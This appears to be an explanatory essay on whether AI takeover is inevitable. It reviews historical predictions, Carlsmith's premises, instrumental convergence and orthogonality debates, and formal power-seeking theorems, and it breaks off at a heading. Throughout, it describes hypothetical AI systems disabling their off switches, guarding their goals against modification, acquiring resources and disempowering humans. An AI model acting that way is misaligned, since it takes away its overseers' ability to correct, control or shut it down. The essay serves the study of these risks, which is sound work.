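# Is AI takeover inevitable? What the arguments assume about incentives, design and capability

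## What it would mean for AI takeover to be inevitable

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, by force, by deception or through a gradual transfer of decisions. Many people who write about the subject treat it as a risk. Some hold that sufficiently advanced AI systems are bound to act against their makers and displace them. That stronger claim rests on premises about what firms and governments have reason to do, what they actually do, what goals a given way of building AI produces, and how much a very capable system could achieve against human resistance. These premises are separate, so a writer can be right about one and wrong about another.

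### The main terms

Disempowerment is broader than takeover. It means that humans lose the ability to decide what happens to them, whether or not they die. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of the dangers researchers attribute to AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) count permanent disempowerment as an existential risk alongside extinction, because humanity could never recover its full potential after either.

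Most arguments for takeover concern agents, systems that make and carry out plans to achieve goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds that the plans must draw on a model of the world. By that standard AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is an agent within its small domain, while a thermostat is not. An agent's final goals are things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are things it wants as a means to something else. "Want" here does not imply feelings. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the standard argument does not assume that AI systems will be conscious or have humanlike desires, only that they will be very good at tasks that help in gaining power.

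Misalignment is a difference between an AI system's goals or behaviour and what its makers intended. It can be minor or serious, and it is not the same as incompetence. Carlsmith gives the example of a stock-trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price. If the program was trying to make money, as its designers intended, it was incompetent but not misaligned. His other example is a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That system is misaligned and may do real harm, but it does not threaten humanity as a whole.

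The grid system does not seek power, meaning that it does not act to gain or keep the ability to influence outcomes. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it. Carlsmith defines "power" loosely as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Other authors use narrower mathematical definitions, and results about one definition do not necessarily apply to another. Power-seeking matters so much in this debate because a malfunctioning system that seeks power would actively oppose efforts to fix it, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the people doing so.

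### The claim since 1863

The prediction that machines will inevitably take over is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius". Butler compared the development of machines to the evolution of species, with usefulness to people acting as natural selection, and concluded that humans were building their own successors. He called machine supremacy "simply a question of time". He expected machines to disempower and domesticate people rather than kill them, so that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better than before.

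Butler then closed the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, which makes sense only if people can still avoid the outcome. He wrote that if people find this destruction impossible, their servitude has already begun. The letter is partly a joke (he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but in it Butler merges, as later writers also tend to, the claim that machines will rule whatever anyone does with the claim that they will rule unless people stop building them.

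Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, returned to Butler in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk he gave on a BBC radio discussion programme. Turing suggested that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. So at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His argument is only about ability and does not explain why machines that could take control would do so. He also presented takeover as something to expect, not as a certainty.

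Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, called machine takeover all but inevitable in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that economic incentives drive people to automate and that arms races push armies towards weapons that act without human approval. Machines that modify themselves towards a will to survive are also more likely to resist being turned off. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article published the day after the book, he traced human dominance to intelligence and described a missile defence network intelligent enough to decide to fire first. He answered the objection that people could switch off such a network by saying that this would leave their own side exposed.

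Even Warwick's claim was conditional. According to his publisher's description of the book, he urged a treaty against the proliferation of such machines, and a treaty would be pointless if nothing could change the result. In Roy Christopher's interview with him, *Kevin Warwick*, he put the argument more cautiously, saying that something more intelligent and more powerful than humans will "most likely" be in control.

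Reviewing *In the Mind of the Machine*, the revised edition of the book, Andrew (1999) pointed out that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate. That definition makes "the more intelligent party will dominate" close to a tautology, and the question becomes whether machines will acquire that kind of intelligence. Andrew also objected that Warwick had compared the wrong sides. A breakaway group of machines would face humans working together with machines that had stayed loyal, which made takeover look "rather less likely".

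The best-known recent version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass every human at almost every mental task. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes in full the book's central thesis, which is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, then everyone on Earth will die.

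The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence with roughly today's methods and knowledge. The methods matter because engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers automatically until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. The thesis does not extend to every conceivable superintelligence. The *Instrumental Convergence* page of the book's website grants that a smarter-than-human AI that cares deeply about people is not impossible.

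Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". Their reasons, as Kraus sets them out, are that AI executives openly plan to build it and stand to profit, that AI systems may speed up AI research, and that no law of physics prevents it. But this is a separate forecast with its own support, and they call on people to make it false by halting the research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted terms for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used to train AI systems and restrict dangerous research. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist.

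### Four strengths of conclusion

"Takeover is coming" can therefore mean at least four things, each needing more support than the last. To see the differences, suppose a laboratory can choose among ten designs for an advanced planning system, and nine of the ten would seek power over the people who run them.

To show that takeover is possible, an argument only has to show that someone could build one of the nine and that it could win. It does not have to show how often this would happen.

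To show that takeover is the default outcome, meaning what happens unless someone makes a special and successful effort to prevent it, the argument needs a premise about how the laboratory chooses among designs. The figure of nine in ten is not enough, because the laboratory's training methods, tests and customers all favour some designs over others, and they might favour the safe one or screen it out. An inference from "most possible designs seek power" to "the design we get will probably seek power" is a counting argument, and it holds only if the actual choice resembles a random draw in the relevant respect. The argument also needs a premise that the system would succeed if it tried to take over.

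A default outcome can be improbable if people are likely to prevent it. Water pipes freeze by default in a hard winter, but most survive because people heat their houses. Someone who accepts that takeover is the default still has to judge how likely people are to try to prevent it, and how likely they are to succeed.

Conditional certainty is the claim that takeover will happen if a stated condition holds, for instance if the laboratory builds any of its ten designs. A single exception defeats this claim, so it is no longer enough that nine of the ten designs seek power. All ten would have to seek power and succeed in taking control. A writer can make such a claim easier to defend by narrowing the condition, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they restrict theirs to present methods, but then it no longer covers a superintelligence that someone builds by other means.

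Even if every such system would take over, takeover is unconditionally inevitable only if somebody is bound to build one, whatever anyone does to prevent it. The laboratory might go bankrupt or lose interest, a government might forbid the project, or researchers might find an eleventh design that works as well and is safe. An argument for unconditional inevitability has to rule out all of these outcomes for every laboratory, for as long as such a system could be built.

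Yudkowsky came close to this last position in a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". According to Kraus, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve AI alignment, "or even try very hard", and that survival was out of reach. His move from the conditional thesis to the near-unconditional one depends on a claim about human conduct, which no fact about AI systems could establish.

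In most of the academic literature, the claim is weaker than inevitability. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments they review as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible, not to prove them or show that they are very probable.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out a complete argument one step at a time, so that a critic can say exactly which step fails. The argument concerns systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The second is that they plan as agents. A program that can write an excellent business plan on request does not qualify unless it produces the plan to promote objectives of its own.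 The third is strategic awareness, which means that their models of the world represent reasonably well what would follow from gaining or losing power over people.

The premises of such an argument can be sorted by what would count as evidence for them. A capability premise is about what AI systems will be able to do, including whether they could overcome human resistance. A design premise is about the goals and habits that a way of building AI produces. An incentive premise is about what people, firms, states or AI systems have reason to do, and an institutional premise is about how laboratories, markets and governments actually behave. The table closely paraphrases Carlsmith's six premises and sorts them into these kinds, though the classification is not his. Each premise is conditional on those above it being true.

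| Premise | Kind | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it will be possible and financially feasible to build systems with all three properties. | Capability | Such systems prove out of reach or too expensive. |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Incentive | Tools that lack planning or strategic awareness do the valuable work just as well. |
| 3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. | Design | Safe systems turn out to be about as easy to build. |
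| 4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives. | Institutional, with a design element | Developers hold the unsafe systems back, or the triggering situations never arise. |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking will scale to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. | Capability, with an institutional element | People, or other AI systems, contain it. |
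| 6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | None of the four: a judgement of value | Humanity's long-term potential survives the loss of control. |

The second premise is weaker than it may look. Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect incentives of this kind, mainly that systems that can plan and understand their situation are useful. He also notes that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require either ability, and that specialised systems may do without them. But even an overwhelming incentive is only a reason to act. Firms sometimes forgo profits, and laws sometimes forbid profitable things. The argument needs developers to release dangerous systems, and it makes that claim only through the word "deployed" in the fourth premise.

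Carlsmith's third premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that seem good enough, not that they will be impossible to build. This difference in difficulty leads to trouble only if some developers settle for the unsafe systems. Carlsmith also distinguishes a system that would never engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input from one that never does so on the inputs it actually receives. The first guarantee is more reassuring, but the second is enough to prevent the harm.

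The fifth premise involves harm on a much larger scale than the fourth. Carlsmith illustrates "high-impact" with damage of more than a trillion dollars in total, which would be a historic disaster but not a takeover. To permanently disempower humanity, the systems must keep winning after people have noticed them. Andrew's point about loyal machines applies at this step, as does Kraus's similar point that a superintelligence might have to contend with billions of humans and perhaps billions of other competent AI agents. The other questions that Kraus considers unsettled also correspond to steps in Carlsmith's argument. The difficulty of alignment affects the third premise, while events before the first superhuman system arrives mainly affect how institutions behave in the fourth and fifth.

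Carlsmith's first five premises cover whether AI systems will take over. He adds the sixth because his subject is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and someone might hold that a world under machine control could still go well. Butler said something similar, at least in jest. Carlsmith does not assume that humans should always keep power. He is concerned with AI systems disempowering people who have lost control of them.

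Each of Carlsmith's six premises builds on those before it. If any one is false, his argument no longer supports his conclusion, and if any one is merely likely, the argument cannot make the conclusion certain. The conclusion could still be true. For example, the second premise would fail if nobody had much reason to want strategically aware planners, but Carlsmith considers the possibility that such systems would emerge anyway as by-products of training for other tasks. They might then end up in the world without anyone having set out to build them.

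Carlsmith says that his is not the only version of the worry and that the main arguments do not depend on the 2070 date. Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which AI systems could acquire power without being vastly more intelligent than people. Software is easy to copy, so a very large population of merely capable systems might prevail by numbers if they cooperated. Humans might also hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when an army gives them control of its drones.

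Grey and Segerie describe systemic risks, in which reliance on AI slowly erodes human control of the economy and politics even though no single system misbehaves. This gradual disempowerment could occur even if Carlsmith's third and fourth premises were false, because it does not require any AI system to seek power. They also discuss deliberate misuse of AI by people. Misuse could be just as catastrophic, but a dictatorship that rules through obedient AI systems would not be an AI takeover, because humans would still be in control.

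## Arguments from what any goal-directed agent would want

Carlsmith's argument needs a reason to expect that AI systems will seek power when nobody asked them to. The most influential reason given is that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to keep operating, gather resources and stop others from interfering. On this view, if people stand in the way of those things, the goal alone is enough to cause conflict, even if the system doesn't resent people or enjoy ruling them.

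### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's two theses

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the argument its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, become more rational, protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. This makes them defaults rather than certainties, and leaves open how hard they would be to counteract.

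Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, discuss an example from Omohundro's later work, a computer whose goal is to play the best possible chess. After improving itself for a while, it works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it has to survive to play at all. Existing game programs don't do this, although they play far better than people. Müller and Cannon point out that an actual chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. The imagined computer becomes dangerous only because it can consider actions other than chess moves, which is roughly what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness.

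Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, divided the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph, with intelligence on one and goals on the other. A superintelligent machine might therefore have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. The thesis is meant to rebut the assumption that a very intelligent machine would be benevolent because it was intelligent. It describes which machines could exist, not how often engineers would build them.

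Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis suggests that people could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, quotes Bostrom's application of this to an agent that wants to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, Bostrom writes, the agent would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with people while that served the calculation, but its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity.

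### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the survival part of the argument with a machine sent for coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", a line Müller and Cannon quote. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine gives a value of 1 to the coffee arriving, 0 to its not arriving, and no value to anything else. It succeeds 95 per cent of the time if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way.

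If the machine leaves its off switch alone, its chance of success is 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931. If it first disables the switch, its chance is 0.95. The gain is only 0.019, but the machine's calculation includes no downside to disabling the switch, so it does. It does this without fearing death or being programmed to protect itself.

The same reasoning gives the machine a reason to keep its goal from being changed. If a technician proposes to reprogram it to fetch tea, the coffee becomes less likely to arrive, so the machine has a reason to avoid the technician. It also has a reason to acquire resources, but it needs only the price of a coffee and perhaps a spare battery. More wealth would do very little to help it fetch one cup. By contrast, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more factories, and more of the metal and energy that people also need.

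The arithmetic also depends heavily on the machine having a single goal. Suppose it also values leaving the switch alone at 0.02, a fiftieth of the value it gives to the coffee. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.951 in total, against 0.95 for disabling it, so the machine doesn't disable it. This is a small version of the counteraction that Omohundro allowed for. With a more ambitious goal, the gain from resisting might be much larger, and designers would need to get the weights right for every way of harming or obstructing people, including ways they had not thought of. How hard that would be depends on how people build AI systems, which the coffee example doesn't address.

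### From useful power to catastrophic power

In one sentence of his convergence thesis, Bostrom goes from what would help an agent to what it will probably do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and adds a stronger one that the argument for catastrophe requires.

The weakest claim, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things, including power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The coffee calculation supports a claim of this kind, and he does not dispute that money would help him with many of his own goals.

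Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. It does not follow from those things being useful to the agents. Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He has uses for the money, but he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes bends these scruples, but he would not abandon them for a large gain. Inferring Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization therefore requires a further premise about what else the agents care about.

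Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that many agents would be likely to pursue such things so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money, but far fewer rob banks, and very few seek total and permanent control over everyone else. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, and partly because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would differ from people in this respect, and would accept the disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of their goals.

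A defender of Bostrom can reply that human restraint is a poor guide to machines. People's scruples come from their upbringing, feelings and dependence on one another, and according to the orthogonality thesis a machine could be very intelligent without any of these. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees restraint, but it shows only that a machine could lack scruples. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires that a wide range of machines probably would lack them, and Thorstad is right that convergence alone does not establish that premise.

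However, takeover might require less than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because one system that sought control and won would be enough, even if a thousand others were content with modest means. Anyone who argues this has to explain why the thousand would not help people stop the one, which was Andrew's objection to Warwick. The argument would then depend on how many systems there are, their relative strength and their willingness to cooperate, rather than on what any agent with a goal would want.

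### How much power a goal calls for

Sharadin doubts that extreme power would even be useful for most goals. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, opening an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues that such an alarming conclusion should rest on a proper account of what it is to promote a goal, even if this requirement can seem obviously met.

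The natural account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. The difficulty is to say more probable than what. Sharadin's example is Artie, an academic who wants tenure and has yet to decide how much to publish. There is an 88 per cent chance that Artie will publish regularly, which gives a 95 per cent chance of tenure. There is a 10 per cent chance of sporadic publication, which gives a 75 per cent chance, and a 2 per cent chance of publishing nothing, which gives a chance of 0.1 per cent. Before the decision, Artie's overall chance of tenure is

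0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911.

Publishing sporadically would lower Artie's chance of getting tenure to 0.75, but publishing nothing would lower it to almost nil. If an action has to improve on the chance the agent had beforehand, then publishing sporadically counts against getting tenure, which is absurd. Sharadin shows that comparing the action with doing nothing, or with simply not taking that action, fails in other cases. He instead compares each action with a named alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

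Claims about resources also need an alternative for comparison. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would plausibly promote almost any goal. But this is worrying only if agents often have to choose between extreme resources and none, and Sharadin remarks that people could prevent this by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. It would be much more worrying if extreme resources promoted almost any goal better than moderate ones, but Sharadin thinks this is false. He is as likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum at the corner shop with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would defeat that goal by becoming enormously rich.

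He reaches the same result under a rival account, in which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. If a millionaire wants to buy gum, gaining another dollar does not bring the world any closer to one in which he has bought it.

One might answer that a million dollars does help a little, since the shop could be shut or sold out. An agent trying to make its success as certain as possible could always find some use for more resources. Sharadin suspects that such reasons to acquire resources would usually be extremely weak. Other concerns would normally outweigh a very weak reason, but the single-minded coffee machine has no other concerns, so even a very weak reason is enough. Examples like the gum are therefore reassuring about agents that balance several concerns or stop when a result is good enough, but much less so about agents that relentlessly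 maximise one thing.

Bostrom's own examples are mostly open-ended goals, which an agent can never finish. Sharadin grants for the sake of argument that an agent with such a goal would be frightening. But Bostrom's conclusion is about superintelligent agents in general, so he would have to show that most of them would have open-ended goals. Sharadin sees no good reason to believe that, and he cites formal work by J. Dmitri Gallow against it. Sharadin also distinguishes having vast resources from pursuing them. He would gladly have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because doing so is difficult and could fail ruinously.

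This last point is persuasive for people and for AI systems of moderate ability. It loses force as an agent becomes more capable, because an agent that could seize what it wanted at little risk would have little reason for caution. Whether caution would restrain an agent with an open-ended goal therefore depends on an assumption about its capability, which the convergence argument does not establish.

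### Whether an intelligent agent would keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon raise a different objection, that the standard argument is invalid. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They think both premises are true if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, but much more of it. People can use general intelligence to question whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

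Müller and Cannon also think that using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises would not help. If both are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people do revise their goals on ethical grounds and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see how the system becomes dangerous. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that realises it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Such a program is already reasoning about things outside the game, and they see no principled reason why it would not also think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

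In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing people is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", it will conclude that killing people is not bad in itself. If "bad" means "causes suffering", it may agree that killing is bad and carry on regardless, because reducing suffering is not its goal.

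Häggström uses a paperclip maximiser to explain why reflecting on a goal need not change it. If the machine considers preserving ecosystems instead, it can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result. Preserving ecosystems would result in fewer, so it keeps its goal. He allows for odd exceptions, such as a more powerful AI system that threatens to smash the machine and destroy paperclips unless it converts to ecosystem preservation, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine would then convert, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

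Häggström concedes that there might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover, and that would move any agent who knew them to act accordingly. If so, most of his reasoning about the paperclip maximiser would fail, and the machine would probably give up paperclips. Philosophers dispute whether such truths exist, whether intelligent agents could discover them, and whether knowing them would be enough to motivate action. Häggström is sceptical but accepts that all three could be true. He also admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending. Even if objective morality exists, it might not favour human survival, as Müller and Cannon also acknowledge.

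Häggström makes the stronger case about validity. General intelligence may well include the ability to reflect on goals, but that ability does not guarantee that an agent will reflect, reach humane conclusions or act on them. Bales and colleagues similarly note that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without any such transformative self-examination. Müller and Cannon have not shown that reflection reliably improves motives, as their argument requires.

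They are right, though, that orthogonality does not show that a generally intelligent agent would keep whatever goal it started with. The argument they criticise is also more modest than it looks. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI would be out of human control, so it assumes the loss of control instead of deriving it. The orthogonality thesis adds only that the uncontrolled system might have terrible goals. Häggström's conclusion is equally modest, that uncertainty about morality lowers the probability of catastrophe without reducing it to zero, which is enough to call the outcome possible and take it seriously.

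### The timing problem

Häggström's paperclip maximiser judges a change of goal by its current goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to do this. They distinguish means-rationality (choosing suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Convergence arguments rely only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality, because doing so is not a failure to take a required means to any goal it has.

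Online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* includes a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and does not press it. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting any of her goals when she stops painting. On this account, she is not irrational at any point.

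This fits a view of instrumental reason that Way (2010) sets out in *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason*. On that view, rationality requires people either to intend the necessary means to their ends or not to intend those ends, so someone can meet the requirement by giving up the end.

The critic who retells Marian's story objects that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping that goal is a necessary means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues answer that Marian leaves the wall unpainted only after she has lost the goal, when this is no longer a failure on her part.

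Another participant in the discussion expresses the difference mathematically. Let s<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world at time t and V<sub>t</sub> the agent's values at that time, so that V<sub>0</sub> is its values now. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>) judges the whole future by its present values, so it resists any change to them. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V<sub>t</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>) judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it has no such reason to resist and would even like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

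The critic seems right about ordinary planners. An agent that buys paint on Monday to use on Tuesday is already judging Tuesday by Monday's goal, and it would be strange for its planning to leave out the goal itself. Such an agent is still possible, though, and the formula shows that resistance to goal change depends on how an agent values the future. Southan accepts in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental rationality. The timing problem therefore offers little reassurance, even though it means that agents aren't guaranteed to preserve their goals. The coffee machine also still has a reason to protect its off switch for as long as coffee is its goal.

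### Whether an advanced agent must maximise expected utility

Most of these examples assume an agent that gives every outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Müller and Cannon trace this model to classical decision theory and note that it describes how a rational agent should choose, not how people do. Thorstad, citing work by Adam Bales, observes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents will fit the model.

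According to a common argument, advanced agents will come to act as if they were maximising expected utility, because otherwise they could be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and, after three swaps, leave it with its original drink and less money. Advanced agents would presumably avoid such losses.

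This is not enough to support the takeover argument. An agent could avoid the trap by refusing any series of trades that would leave it worse off than when it started, even if its preferences stayed inconsistent. More importantly, consistency limits how an agent's preferences fit together but puts almost no limit on what those preferences are. An agent that always prefers following instructions to disobeying them, and stopping on request to carrying on, can maximise expected utility. To conclude that a consistent agent would come into conflict with humans, one must also assume that it cares about distant states of the world and does not much mind how it brings them about.

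Researchers also disagree about whether advanced AI systems need goals. Carlsmith expects people to build them with goals, deliberately or not, while Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's view that people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense.

The argument is strongest for an agent that plans across the whole world, has an open-ended goal, judges the future by that goal, and gives little weight to what happens to people. If such an agent were also capable enough to win, people would have good reason to expect a takeover, even if it bore them no ill will. But Bales and colleagues note that safety depends on the goals AI systems will actually have. Human intentions, technical limits and training will all constrain those goals, and we can't tell from the concept of a goal alone whether the result will be an agent of this dangerous kind. Many critics find the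 informal arguments on this point unpersuasive, and Thorstad reports that a growing number of theorists have therefore tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents will seek power.

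## Theorems about power-seeking

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) offered what they describe as the first formal theory of what ideally rational agents tend to do across many possible goals. They hoped to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected intelligent machines to seek power and others who replied that this projected human instincts onto machines. They proved that, in their model, the tendency to seek power comes from the layout of the agent's environment and requires no such instinct. How much this matters for real AI systems depends on how well the proof's assumptions describe them.

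### A robot with an off switch

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices. The model specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible. Later rewards usually count for less: with a discount rate of 0.9, a reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it comes one step later and by 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

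Consider a robot that must either shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to one permanent outcome. Staying on lets the robot choose among three other permanent outcomes, such as ending up in the kitchen, the garage or the garden. The robot is patient, so the extra step makes no difference to it. We don't know what it values, except that the rewards for the four outcomes are 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the reward of 10 in six of the 24 possible orders, and one of the other outcomes has it in the remaining 18. If all the orders are equally likely, staying on is best with probability 3/4.

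The robot's favourite outcome is more likely to be one of the three than the fourth, so the argument holds even if the robot doesn't dislike being off. It also holds whatever the exact rewards are, provided they all differ.

Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by counting permutations. They take a reward function, reassign its numbers to the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. An action tends to be optimal if, whatever reward function they start with, at least as many permutations favour it as favour the alternative. "Most" can therefore mean a tie, although they also prove that when one action offers strictly more options, the alternative does not tend to be optimal. The count weights all permutations equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some than others.

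Their definition of power draws on the philosophical idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write it in capitals, and define the POWER of a state s at discount rate γ as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a randomly drawn reward function, V*<sub>R</sub> is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect from s onwards, and E is the average over draws of R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front converts a total over time into an average per step.

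Suppose that each of the robot's four rewards is a random number between 0 and 1. Once the robot is off, it can get only the reward for being off, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can still choose among the other three outcomes, it can pick the one with the highest reward, which averages 3/4.

Turner and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For most reward functions, one state has at least as much POWER as another if the first state's possible futures contain a copy of the second's. "Copy" means that relabelling some states would turn the second state's futures into part of the first's. An action that leads to the larger set of futures also tends to be optimal, provided that the agent is choosing between the two sets and cannot reach either one later by another route.

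These results hold at every discount rate, but few environments have such exact symmetries. Another of their results covers many more environments by considering only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to stay for ever in any one state if they have others to choose from. A robot of this kind might pause in the middle of a room, but it would rarely have a reason to stay there for ever. A robot cannot leave the shutdown state, so robots that tend not to stay in it must tend not to enter it. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, in which a ghost that catches the player ends the game. A player who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting patterns of play. Most permutations of the rewards therefore favour survival, although most do not resemble the game's real scoring.

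Having more power is not always optimal, even in the model. In one example, an agent can go north to a place from which it can reach three final outcomes, or take a more direct route to a place from which it can reach only two of them. Going north gives it more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But the direct route is optimal with probability 2/3, because the agent's favourite outcome is usually one of those two, and going north would only delay reaching it.

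The proofs also assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that it acts perfectly. The last assumption can overstate an agent's power. For example, some policy would lead any reader to pick a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that readers have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues, who give this example, expect their main conclusions to carry over to less perfect agents, but they caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

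### From staying on to taking over

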